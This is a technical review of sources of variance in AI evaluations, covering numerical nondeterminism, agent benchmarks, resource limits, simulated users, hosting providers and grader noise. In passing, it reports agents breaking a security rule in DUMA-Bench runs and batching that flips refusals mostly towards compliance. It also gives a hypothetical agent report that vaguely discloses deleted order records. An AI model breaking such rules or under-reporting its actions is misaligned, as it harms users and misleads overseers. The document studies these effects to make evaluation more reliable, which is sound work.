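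Real shifts can be much larger than 0.002. Yuan and colleagues show two greedy answers to the same question diverging. In one computation, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. The gap between the two words' logits moved by about 0.125, the distance between neighbouring BF16 numbers in the range from 16 to 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step could explain the reversal.

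At *T* = 1, this shift would lower the probability of "know" by about 3 percentage points, so numerical effects on a single token are not always negligible, though they are usually much smaller. In the GH200 tests, the mean KL divergence (a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between repeated computations was only 0.00016. This implies that the probability of any given token changed by less than 0.9 percentage points on average. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel over many runs, provided that no server configuration consistently shifts the probabilities in one direction.

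### Number formats and hardware

The near-tie between "know" and "have" comes from a larger experiment on numerical precision. Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, two of them reasoning models, on mathematics and programming problems. They used 12 set-ups, combining two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and three batch sizes.

Standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 set-ups at *T* = 0, in percentage points:

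| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The figure of 9.15 points is large partly because AIME'24 has only 30 problems, which makes each one worth 3.3 points. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. The text of its answers varied far more than its scores. In BF16, the answers to over 90% of the MATH500 problems differed somewhere between set-ups, compared with 2.2% in FP32. Answer length also varied widely for the two reasoning models, with a standard deviation per problem that averaged more than 9,000 tokens on AIME'24.

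These experiments changed the hardware as well as the batch size, so they show how well one laboratory could reproduce another's results, not how much results vary on a single server. The number of GPUs matters because the software splits sums across them and combines the parts. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* describes kernels that remove this dependence by keeping the same order of addition within and across GPUs.

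Higher precision reduces rounding errors but doesn't eliminate them. Full FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits but calculates in 32. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of the answers diverged when they used it.

Yuan and colleagues also tested the models at *T* = 0.7. With BF16 and 16 runs per AIME problem, the standard deviation of average accuracy across six set-ups was between 0.6 and 1.7 points, depending on the model. They conclude that low precision adds variance beyond the intended randomness, but ordinary sampling could explain the whole effect. Sampling alone can give an average over 480 runs a standard error of up to 2.3 points. Once rounding has changed one token, the rest of the run differs even with the same random seed, so each set-up in effect draws a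 new sample. With 64 runs per problem, the spread in BF16 fell to between 0.2 and 0.9 points, as expected if it came mostly from sampling. At this temperature, rounding makes individual runs hard to reproduce, but there is little sign that it changes average accuracy.

### How a small difference grows

Longer runs contain more near-ties. Suppose two greedy runs that have matched so far have a 1 in 1,000 chance of diverging at each token. After 1,000 tokens, 63% of such pairs will have diverged, and after 10,000 almost all will have. Repeated agent runs are especially likely to diverge because agents may write many thousands of tokens on a single task.

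*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much this affects an agent's score. The study combined three open models with two *scaffolds*, the programs that connect a model to its tools. Each of the six resulting agents attempted the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified ten times at *T* = 0 and ten times at a higher temperature recommended for its model, for a total of 60,000 runs. For each agent at each temperature, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

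The scores were no more repeatable at *T* = 0 than at the higher temperature. Qwen3-32B with the R2E-Gym scaffold solved between 19.8% and 25.2% of the problems at *T* = 0. None of the six agents had a lower standard deviation at *T* = 0, and some had a higher one. An evaluator therefore cannot count on greedy decoding to make an agent's score repeatable. The results do not show that it makes scores less stable, because each standard deviation comes from only ten scores and is uncertain by roughly a quarter.

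Greedy decoding (*T* = 0) delayed the first difference between runs. For DeepSWE-preview with the simpler scaffold, nano-agent, the median first difference between two runs of the same problem came at token 5 at *T* = 1 and at token 56 at *T* = 0. For Qwen3-32B with the same scaffold, the median was token 9 at *T* = 0.6 and token 32 at *T* = 0. The runs are much longer than this, so even at *T* = 0 two runs can differ for nearly their whole length.

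In one problem, the agent had to change the class that splits lists into pages in Django, a web framework. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at *T* = 0 produced the same reasoning for 93 tokens. At token 94, one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run then searched one file, while the second searched a whole directory. The first put its new code in the wrong place, broke the file's syntax and failed. The second found the right place and solved the problem.

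A single pair of runs cannot show that the choice between "search" and "check" decided the outcome, because the runs also differed in many ways after that point. Resampling from each word could test this.

The variation in scores also includes any effect of the tools and test machines, which Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure separately. In the Django example, the runs split before the agent had used a tool, so a tool's output cannot have caused the first difference. The same is probably true of many other pairs, since the first split usually came early. Slow commands or failed tests could have changed the results later in the run. The 2.2 to 6.0 points therefore combine numerical differences, any tool effects and, at the higher temperatures, random sampling.

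### Batching and refusals

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether batching can affect a model's refusals. The first tests used three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at *T* = 0 and gave each model the same prompts under different serving conditions, such as alone or in batches of up to 32. An automatic scorer compared the responses to each prompt under at least two conditions. Its label changed in 0.51% of the comparisons for safety prompts and 0.14% of those for ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions.

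Kadadekar manually reviewed 63 rows where the model's behaviour appeared to change and found a real change in only 17. The other 46 were scoring errors, such as rows where the model refused both times but in different words. After correcting for these errors, Kadadekar puts the overall rate of real changes at about 0.16%.

The first tests also suggested that safety behaviour is more fragile than other behaviour, but a larger test of 15 models did not support this. Labels changed about as often on safety prompts as on the others, and the rate on safety prompts ranged from 0% to 2.39% depending on the model. Models whose wording changed more between batch conditions also tended to change their refusals more often, with a correlation of 0.91. Responses changed from compliance to refusal 159 times and from refusal to compliance 81 times. This part of the study relied on automatic scoring, so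 some of these changes may also be false alarms.

To test whether batching was the cause, Kadadekar took 55 rows whose labels had changed in the first tests and ran them again on a new server. With standard vLLM, 22 labels changed again. With batch-invariant kernels, no labels changed and every text stayed exactly the same. The other 33 labels did not change again under standard vLLM, perhaps because a near-tie on one machine is not always a near-tie on another. Since all 55 rows were chosen because their labels had changed before, 22 out of 55 does not estimate how often batching changes refusals in general.

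Kadadekar also varied the other requests in the batch and found no overall effect on refusals, although the experiment could have missed any effect smaller than 4.7 points. Of the 31 changes between refusal and compliance, 28 were towards compliance. That pattern is worth following up, but Kadadekar could confirm in only 22.1% of cases that the requests had shared a batch.

The 0.16% figure is the best available estimate of the direct effect on refusals, but it comes from three very small models and one reviewer's judgement. It is also far below the rates Larsen found at *T* = 0. Larsen ran every request five times and labelled partial compliance separately, which gave changes more chances to appear. Kadadekar did not test larger models or long agent runs, which might also give different results.

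### Support for deterministic inference

Anyone who runs an open model on their own servers can now remove most numerical nondeterminism. SGLang, another widely used open-source serving program, added a deterministic mode in September 2025, built on Thinking Machines Lab's kernels and described in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025). vLLM has a similar mode. Both are still off by default at the end of 2026, and vLLM's is still in beta. Its developers have checked vLLM's mode on models including DeepSeek-V3.1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but it does not yet cover some unusual model sizes when several GPUs share the work.

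Deterministic modes also work above temperature 0. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* explains that each request can carry a seed, and that the same seed then always produces the same response. Responses still vary across seeds, so an evaluator can sample at *T* = 1, estimate how often a behaviour occurs at that temperature, and later reproduce any run exactly by reusing its seed.

These modes can slow inference. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that a single deterministic request can force its whole batch onto slower kernels, which cut tokens per second by 56% in one test. Faster batch-invariant kernels may be feasible, but they would take extensive work for each model and type of hardware. *LLM-42* suggests this may be why deterministic inference was still used mostly for debugging and verification in early 2026.

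Newer methods are faster. *CoRun* (2026) keeps standard kernels but controls the size and shape of each batch, and it handled 15% to 324% more work than batch-invariant inference. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) fixes only the few values that determine which kernel the software uses. In its tests, *Detent* took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard settings, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for vLLM's and SGLang's own deterministic modes.

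Some developers also design their systems to be deterministic from the start. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes batch-invariant kernels for both training and running the model, and reports that they reduce speed very little.

Commercial services offer weaker guarantees. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes a seed setting that makes outputs "(mostly) deterministic" when all other settings are the same. A user on OpenAI's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that the company has marked this setting as outdated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, warns in *Reproducible output* that responses can vary even when the seed and the reported system version are the same, and that longer responses generally vary more.

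Some of Anthropic's models do not allow greedy decoding. According to Anthropic's *Migration guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default value. Evaluators therefore have to sample from these models. Rounding still affects the models' probabilities, but the random draw will usually hide this much smaller effect.

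## How much do tools, simulated users and test machines add?

An agent's runs could differ even if the model computed the same probabilities every time, because tools, simulated users and test machines do not always behave the same way. This *environment randomness* affects the outcome in three ways.

Some differences between runs change what the model reads. A web search returns new results, a clock gives a later date, or a simulated customer words a reply differently. The model may then act differently because it has different information, even though it is working normally.

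A run can end early or be badly disrupted if the test machine runs out of memory, the time limit expires, or the network drops a request. A grader that checks whether the task was finished will usually record such a run as a failure.

Drift happens more slowly, as when a software package gets an update, a website disappears, or a company changes the model behind an unchanged name. Repeating a scenario in one afternoon does not reveal drift, because those runs may all agree and still differ from runs a month later.

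### Seeding, replaying and freezing

A seed can make random draws repeatable, including those of a model that plays a user. *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation* (2026) used seed 42 for both sides of a conversation, with a temperature of 0 for the agent and 0.7 for the user. But a seed repeats a reply only if the text before it is the same, so the conversation can change once the agent phrases one question differently. Server load can also change the model's arithmetic, even with a fixed seed.

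Another method is to record each tool's reply and return it whenever the agent makes the same call again. This fails when the agent makes a call that was not recorded, such as a search with new keywords.

Evaluators can also replay a finished run to check its outcome. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) replayed 4,320 runs of τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve customers played by another model. The benchmark's scoring function had overwritten the agent's version of the database with the reference solution before Chen's program read it, so the program graded the reference solution. The saved labels gave a success rate of 94.3%, while replaying the agents' calls on a clean database gave 65.5%.

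Freezing means saving the starting state, fixing the exact version of every package and, if possible, cutting off the internet. It prevents most drift in the test environment. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benchmarks as Software* that it also makes tests less realistic, since agents in ordinary use have to cope with packages and websites that change.

None of these methods stops a run from crashing when it needs more memory or time than the evaluator allows.

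### Memory limits

The best evidence on such limits comes from Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026). Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands into a computer. Its scores did not match the public leaderboard, and machine errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail.

Each task runs in a *container*, an isolated environment with its own share of the machine. The benchmark recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed that amount but killed any container that exceeded it, even for a moment. The leaderboard's system let containers exceed it briefly.

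Anthropic then ran the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. Three of them show the pattern:

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | (baseline) |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No detectable change |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

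Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, prevented crashes but barely raised the agent's success rate, because most of the runs that crashed would have failed anyway. Success rates in this range varied by just under 2 percentage points, which Anthropic could not distinguish from chance.

Beyond that point, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4. Even if every run that no longer crashed had succeeded, that would explain only 1.6 points of the rise. The rest must have come from runs in which the agent could now use methods that need a lot of memory. In one task, fitting a statistical model, some models begin by installing a large collection of standard packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before they have written any code of their own. Other models write the mathematics from scratch and stay within the limit. Removing the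 limit therefore made the test more reliable, but it also made it easier for approaches that need a lot of memory.

The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each, and the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the memory.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify two resource amounts for each task, one that the machine guarantees and a higher one at which it kills the container. The two should be close enough that any difference between scores at each is within chance. Until benchmarks do this, Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless both models ran under the same documented settings.

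### Why a fixed limit and a random crash have different effects

The 6-point gap is between settings, so it cannot explain why two runs under the same setting disagree. Each setting biases all its runs in the same direction. If a model always starts a task by installing packages that exceed the limit, every run fails in the same way. The results are then consistent, but they give little evidence of whether the model could have solved the task.

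Random failures within one setting do make runs differ. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *q* when the machine works, the machine fails at random in a fraction *f* of runs, and the grader counts those runs as failures. The observed success rate is then (1 − *f*)*q*, and the variance of a single outcome is

(1 − *f*)*q* · [1 − (1 − *f*)*q*].

Suppose random crashes cause 5.8% of runs to fail (*f* = 5.8%). On a task that the model would otherwise always solve, the success rate falls from 100% to 94.2% and the variance rises from 0 to 0.055. On a task that it would otherwise solve half the time, the success rate falls from 50% to 47.1%, but the variance hardly changes, from 0.250 to 0.249. Random crashes are therefore easy to notice on tasks with stable results and very hard to notice on tasks where the model is already inconsistent, although they lower the average in both cases.

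*VAmoS Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, had such failures in 57 of its 3,300 simulated phone calls. Of these, 55 never connected, and the other two connected but gave the grader nothing from the caller to assess. The benchmark counts all 57 as misses, which lowers the overall completion rate by at most 1.7 points. Whether to count crashed runs at all is a separate decision about the estimate.

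Test machines can also affect results without failing, when the score depends on timing. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which scores agents on how much they speed up a program, measured this effect by judging finished programs, including 96 by GPT-6 Astra, two more times each. An agent's score had a standard deviation of about 1.5 points across repeated judgements of the same programs, compared with 2.5 to 4.4 points across independent runs. By this estimate, judging accounts for about a third of the variance between runs and the agent for the rest, but the split is very uncertain because there were only three runs.

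In the same test, ten programs changed between correct and incorrect. Seven of them gave numerical results close to the limit of permitted error, and the other three failed to run on one occasion.

### Time limits and Terminal-Bench 4.0

Time limits can affect scores even more than memory limits. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of all failed runs had hit the time limit. The share varied by scaffold, from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code.

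Buchanan and colleagues also ran OpenAI's models with two scaffolds, OpenAI's own Codex and the simpler Terminus-2. Under the standard time limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with Codex. When both scaffolds had up to 32 times as long, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2 had scored lower mainly because it was slower and ran out of time.

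A time limit can make a run's outcome depend on how busy the model's server is with other people's requests. If a task takes 58 minutes when the server is quiet and 62 when it is busy, the run finishes within a one-hour limit only when the server is quiet. Anthropic noticed that success rates on its tests changed with the time of day, probably for this reason, but has not measured the effect.

Terminal-Bench's developers tried to remove such effects in version 4.0, released in the summer of 2026. Following Anthropic's method, they ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose reasonable settings that did not affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours, which leading models rarely or never reach. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by one of the benchmark's reviewers, adds that processor and memory allowances also rose, because some agents had failed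 only for lack of resources. The developers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight.

Most of the remaining errors are refusals and responses that exceed the maximum length. But a time limit that doesn't affect one model can still cut off another. Claude Sonnet 5 still ran out of time on some tasks, and the length of its runs varied widely. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5.

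Terminal-Bench's version numbers now indicate which old results remain usable. If the tasks or resources change, the first number goes up and evaluators must run the agents again. If only the grading changes, the second number goes up and evaluators only have to regrade the old runs. Changing a time limit can also affect what the model reads, because Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit since version 3.0.

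### Defects in 28 of 89 tasks

Terminal-Bench 2.0 passed human review and deliberate attempts to cheat before its release. Within months, users filed more than 50 defect reports. Buchanan and colleagues then audited the benchmark with AI agents that collected these reports, read old transcripts and proposed repairs for human maintainers to check. The audit found 28 tasks that needed repair, some for more than one reason.

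In 57% of the 28 tasks, the instructions and the grader disagreed. 43% had drifted, and 29% had too few resources or another problem with the test environment. The benchmark had frozen its software images, but tasks still drifted because they could download files from the internet. The release note for the repaired version (Terminal-Bench, 2026) reported nine drifted tasks, while the later paper reports 12.

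The repairs raised one agent's score by 12 points, but the environment's effect was much smaller than that. Five tasks whose graders had rejected valid solutions accounted for about 63% of the total change in success rates on the repaired tasks. Buchanan and colleagues cite a separate revision by the Chinese company Z.ai that is a better guide to the environment's effect. In that revision, fixes to the environment alone changed Claude Opus 4.5's score by 5.5 points.

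The ranking of the 19 agents hardly changed between the two versions (rank correlation 0.958), though some agents moved by up to three places.

Maintainers can detect some drift by rerunning each task's reference solution. If a solution that used to pass now fails, something in the environment has changed. This check misses changes that leave the reference solution working but make the task easier or harder for an agent.

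### Simulated users

In τ-bench and its successors, the model that plays the customer gets instructions about what the customer wants and writes its own messages. *From Conversation to Query Execution* (2025), which uses this design to test agents that search hospital records, is one of the few papers to measure directly how much such conversations vary. For most tasks, the longest and shortest conversations under the same instructions differed by one to three user messages. The agent's questions also varied, so the simulated user may not have caused all of the difference.

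Adding a simulated user to a test can change the results. In *DUMA-Bench*, Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with and without an active simulated user. The agent broke a security rule in 41.1% of runs with the user and 26.9% without. The two versions of the test differed in several ways, so the user's messages may not account for the whole gap. The comparison is between two settings, so it also doesn't show how much a simulated user varies from run to run.

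Variation from other sources is easy to mistake for an effect of the simulated user. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a coding agent gets feedback from the user only after its first attempt fails, so first attempts should be the same whether or not the test includes a user. At temperature 0, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) still changed between pass and fail across two such runs. With a different coding model, 12.7% changed. Someone who compared only the final results might have attributed these changes to the user's feedback.

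Total scores are much steadier than individual outcomes. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) repeated its whole test three times, with a fresh environment, simulated user and agent each time. The standard deviation of the success rate was 1.21 points for GPT-5.4 and 0.70 for Kimi 2.6. These figures include every source of variation, so the simulated user probably added no more than about a point to the variation in the total score.

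The choice of model to play the user matters more. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the simulated customer:

| Model playing the customer | Agent's success rate | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |
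| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |

The 8.9-point gap between the two Claude models is about three times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although this is the largest of six possible gaps and each rate comes from only three runs. The choice of simulated customer, like a memory limit, shifts every run in the same direction.

The effects are similar or smaller in newer benchmarks. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), the standard deviation across simulated users was 2.2 points on one measure of success and 1.4 on another. *OmniaBench* (2026) reports an average spread of 7.24% of the score, which would be 3.6 points for an agent that scores 50%. The ranking of the three agents it compared did not change.

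Simulated users also make mistakes, and some decide the outcome. A simulated customer who invents an order number, for example, can make a task impossible for any agent. For *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), people checked conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the user. They found errors serious enough to prevent success in 13% of airline conversations and 12% of retail ones, but only 6% of mobile phone ones. In the phone tasks, the user has a simulated phone with a limited set of actions, so GPT-4.1 has less room to invent things.

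Later figures range widely. Annotators for *τ-Knowledge* (2026) found such errors in only 4 of 194 conversations. In *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version, the rate was 23.9% when GLM-5.2 played the user and 50.0% when Qwen3.5 did, with GLM-5.2 as the agent both times. GPT-5.6 Sol checked for errors in that test and may have been stricter than the human annotators in other studies. Better instructions can also reduce errors. In *BizAgentBench* (2026), the simulated user broke the rules of the conversation on 4 of 50 tasks, and on none after the developers rewrote its prompt.

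These error rates do not show how much the simulated user adds to the variation between runs of the same scenario. A mistake that the user makes in one run out of five makes the runs differ, but if unclear instructions lead it to make the same mistake in every run, the result is a consistent bias. Annotators would have to check many conversations for each task to tell these apart.

Even a simulated user that makes no mistakes may not behave like a real customer. Seshadri and colleagues had people in four countries take the customer's place on 18 of the retail tasks. On tasks where GPT-4o had failed all five runs with a simulated customer, it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five runs, it succeeded in only 39.0% of conversations with them. Selection probably explains part of the rise from 0% to 30.8%. If GPT-4o's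 true success rate on a task is 20%, it has a 33% chance of failing five times in a row, so some of the tasks it always failed would have looked easier in a second simulation.

### Changes in the service behind the model

Most evaluators send their requests to a company's servers and cannot freeze what runs there. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), for example, describes three separate bugs that affected Claude models at overlapping times in August and early September 2025.

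The first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the responses worse. It affected 0.8% of requests when it began on August 5. After Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic across servers, the share reached 16% in the worst hour of August 31. On Amazon's cloud service the peak was only 0.18%, so the same test on the same day could give different results depending on where the evaluator bought access.

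The second bug occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third made the software discard the most likely token, but only for certain batch sizes and configurations. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

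The routing bug also made errors cluster, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests in the same conversation tended to go there too. Clustering changes how runs differ even when the overall share of misrouted requests stays the same. Suppose an agent run consists of ten requests and 16% of all requests are misrouted. If each request were misrouted independently, 83% of runs would contain at least one misrouted request. If all ten requests in a run always went to the same server, 16% of runs would be misrouted from start to finish and the other 84% would be unaffected.

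An open model's results can also depend on which company hosts it. An Epoch AI study, reported in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*, tested GLM-4.6 on a set of science questions through 15 providers. Accuracy ranged from about 80% to below 40%. Causes of such gaps include rate limits, truncated answers and settings that providers passed on incorrectly. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* calls provider bugs and instability the biggest source of evaluation errors. A 40-point gap like this is mostly a fixed difference between providers, but rate limits at busy times can also make one provider's results vary from run to run.

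A provider may sometimes serve something other than the named model. *Model Equality Testing* (2024) compared samples from 31 commercial services with the models that Meta had published. Some services' outputs differed more from the original model's than an entirely different model's would have. But a mismatch can have a harmless cause. *DiFR* (2025) found that five services for Llama 3.1 8B differed from a reference copy by varying amounts, and notes that either a different template for formatting the conversation or a compressed model could produce such a result.

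*Forty Questions* (2026) identifies models from their one-word answers to everyday questions. Forty answers were enough to pick the right model from 94 candidates 92.5% of the time. Of 96 services on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, 92 matched the model they were advertised as. One of the others appeared to be the right model with its reasoning switched off. Another was sold as Meta's Llama 4 Maverick but matched Google's Gemma 4. Its provider replied that it was serving Meta's official release, but did not explain why the token counts it billed for matched Gemma's. The other two cases remained unresolved.

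The same study found that some models received text that the caller had not sent. If this hidden text includes the current date, two runs on different days have different inputs even though the evaluator's prompt is identical.

Sending a short set of known questions before and after each test can therefore reveal a substituted model, but it is much less likely to reveal a fault that affects only a few requests. At the routing bug's initial rate of 0.8%, forty independent requests would have had a 27% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once.

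## How much of the difference comes from the grader?

Two runs can produce identical transcripts and still get different outcomes, because a grader may label the same text differently on two occasions. This *grader noise* is easy to confuse with two other problems. *Grader bias* is a consistent tendency to label too strictly or too leniently. Disagreement between graders means two graders give the same transcript different labels, even if each would repeat its own label every time.

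Suppose the agent in the shop scenario always ends its report with "Clean-up complete. Some additional order records were removed." A noisy grader sometimes labels this an omission and sometimes a disclosure. A lenient grader labels it a disclosure every time, although most careful readers would not. If the evaluator uses the same grader throughout, only noise can give identical transcripts different labels.

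A grader that makes the same errors every time can still label two answers differently when only their wording differs. For example, a program that searches for certain phrases may recognise one refusal and miss another with the same meaning. Errors like this help explain why Kadadekar confirmed only 17 of 63 apparent changes in behaviour when reviewing them by hand.

### Programs, language models and people

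Software tests are less dependable than a program that compares an answer with a stored solution, because they run the agent's code, and the result can depend on timing, random inputs or a network connection. Programmers call a test *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) describes SWE-bench's test suites as deterministic, which is true only if none of the tests is flaky. Some programs in *Accelerate Bench* changed between correct and incorrect on a second judging, which shows that flaky tests do occur.

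Many evaluations use a language model as the grader, or *judge*. Random sampling and rounding affect its verdicts just as they affect the responses of the model under test.

People can also contradict themselves, but Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, point out that existing benchmarks do not record whether a human judge would give the same label twice. Agreement between people is better documented, and it depends heavily on the task. For *MM-ToolSandBox*, three experts labelled 100 agent transcripts as passes or failures, and pairs of experts agreed on 89% of them on average. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five experienced markers grade the same physics essays. Two markers' scores for an essay differed by about 7 points out of 100 on average, and their rankings of the essays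 were almost unrelated (correlation 0.054).

### How often judges reverse a verdict

Haldar and Hockenmaier gave three open models the same grading tasks three times, with the same prompt and settings. They measured consistency with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

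In the first task, the judge decided whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. Alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. If a judge used both labels equally often, chance alone would produce 50% disagreement, and two readings of the same summary would disagree 34%, 19% and 11% of the time, respectively.

The judges were less consistent when they had to pick the better of two conversations or declare a tie. Qwen3-32B was again the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases. When its three verdicts were not all the same, at least two of the three pairs disagreed, so two randomly chosen verdicts on the same case disagreed at least about 26% of the time.

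All three judges are open models from 2024 and 2025, so the best current judges may have lower rates. But *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) also found that scores changed with the random seed when it collected repeated ratings from 12 judge models, three of them trained specifically for judging.

An evaluator can switch off the judge's sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this makes judges less accurate, but the drops were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no larger than the standard deviation between single sampled runs. Taking the majority of three sampled verdicts had a clearer effect, raising accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points. Without sampling, a judge that used to get a borderline transcript wrong on 40% of readings will get it either right or wrong every time, so the label becomes repeatable, but random error can become consistent bias.

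A judge's verdicts can contradict each other even if the judge repeats every one exactly. *TrustJudge* (2025) describes judges that score response A below response B but choose A when comparing the two directly. Judges also produce cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These contradictions make it less clear what the labels mean, but they do not make runs differ when the grading question stays the same.

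### Temperature and repeated marking

The results of two studies of automated marking seem to conflict on whether the judge's temperature matters. Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 1,151 short physics answers at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.8. When it had no model solution to mark against, its average error was between 0.185 and 0.197 of the available marks at all three temperatures.

The average error can stay stable even when the marks for individual answers change. At temperature 0, the judge gave between 89% and 93% of answers the same mark in all five runs, depending on whether it had a solution to compare with. At the higher temperatures the share was 91% to 97%, so sampling added no visible noise. One likely reason is that the judge returned only a number, and most questions were worth one or two marks. If one mark is far more probable than the others, the judge will nearly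 always choose it at any of these temperatures.

Essay marks were much less repeatable. None of the 60 scripts got the same total in all six runs at temperature 0. A script's total had a standard deviation of about 3 points out of 100, and some totals moved by as much as 15. Totals are less likely to match exactly because each combines five essays marked out of 20, but even of the individual essays, only about 10% kept the same mark. The runs used two hosting companies, whose average marks differed by only about 2 points, so most of the variation must have another cause, and numerical nondeterminism is the obvious candidate.

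Hajizada and colleagues, by contrast, found GPT-5 at temperature 1 much less consistent than GPT-4.1 at temperature 0. The largest change in any student's total was 5 points with GPT-5 and 1 point with GPT-4.1. Consistency also varies within a model family. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini repeated 47.8% of totals, while GPT-4.1 repeated 65.2%.

Totals also make small inconsistencies look larger. If a homework has ten questions and each has a 95% chance of getting the same mark in all five runs, all ten marks will stay the same only 60% of the time.

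The two studies are compatible. Yeadon and colleagues changed the temperature of one model and found no effect on short answers, while Hajizada and colleagues compared different models on long, partly open-ended homework. Neither study isolates the effect of temperature on open-ended marking.

An older experiment did hold the model fixed. Messing reports that Gilardi and colleagues had ChatGPT classify political texts twice at a temperature of 0.2 and twice at 1. The two sets of labels agreed 97% of the time at the lower temperature and 91% at the higher one. A higher temperature can therefore make a judge less consistent, though that model dates from 2023.

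### Regrading the same agent runs

*MM-ToolSandBox* offers a rare comparison between grader noise and the total variation between runs. Its agents carry out tasks that involve images and phone apps, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, passes a run only if it meets all five criteria. The developers repeated the whole test three times and also had the judge grade one fixed set of transcripts three times.

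Standard deviation of the success rate, in percentage points:

| Agent | Judge repeated on fixed transcripts | Whole test repeated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.95 | 1.21 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Dividing the squares of these figures would attribute 62% of GPT-5.4's variance to the judge and 127% of Kimi's. The judge's share can't exceed 100%, because repeating the whole test includes grading it again.

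Three repeats are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the observed value to about six times that value. For the judge, the observed standard deviation of 0.95 points gives an interval of 0.5 to 6 points. For the whole test, 1.21 points gives an interval of 0.6 to 7.6. The results are compatible with the judge causing nearly all of the variation or very little of it.

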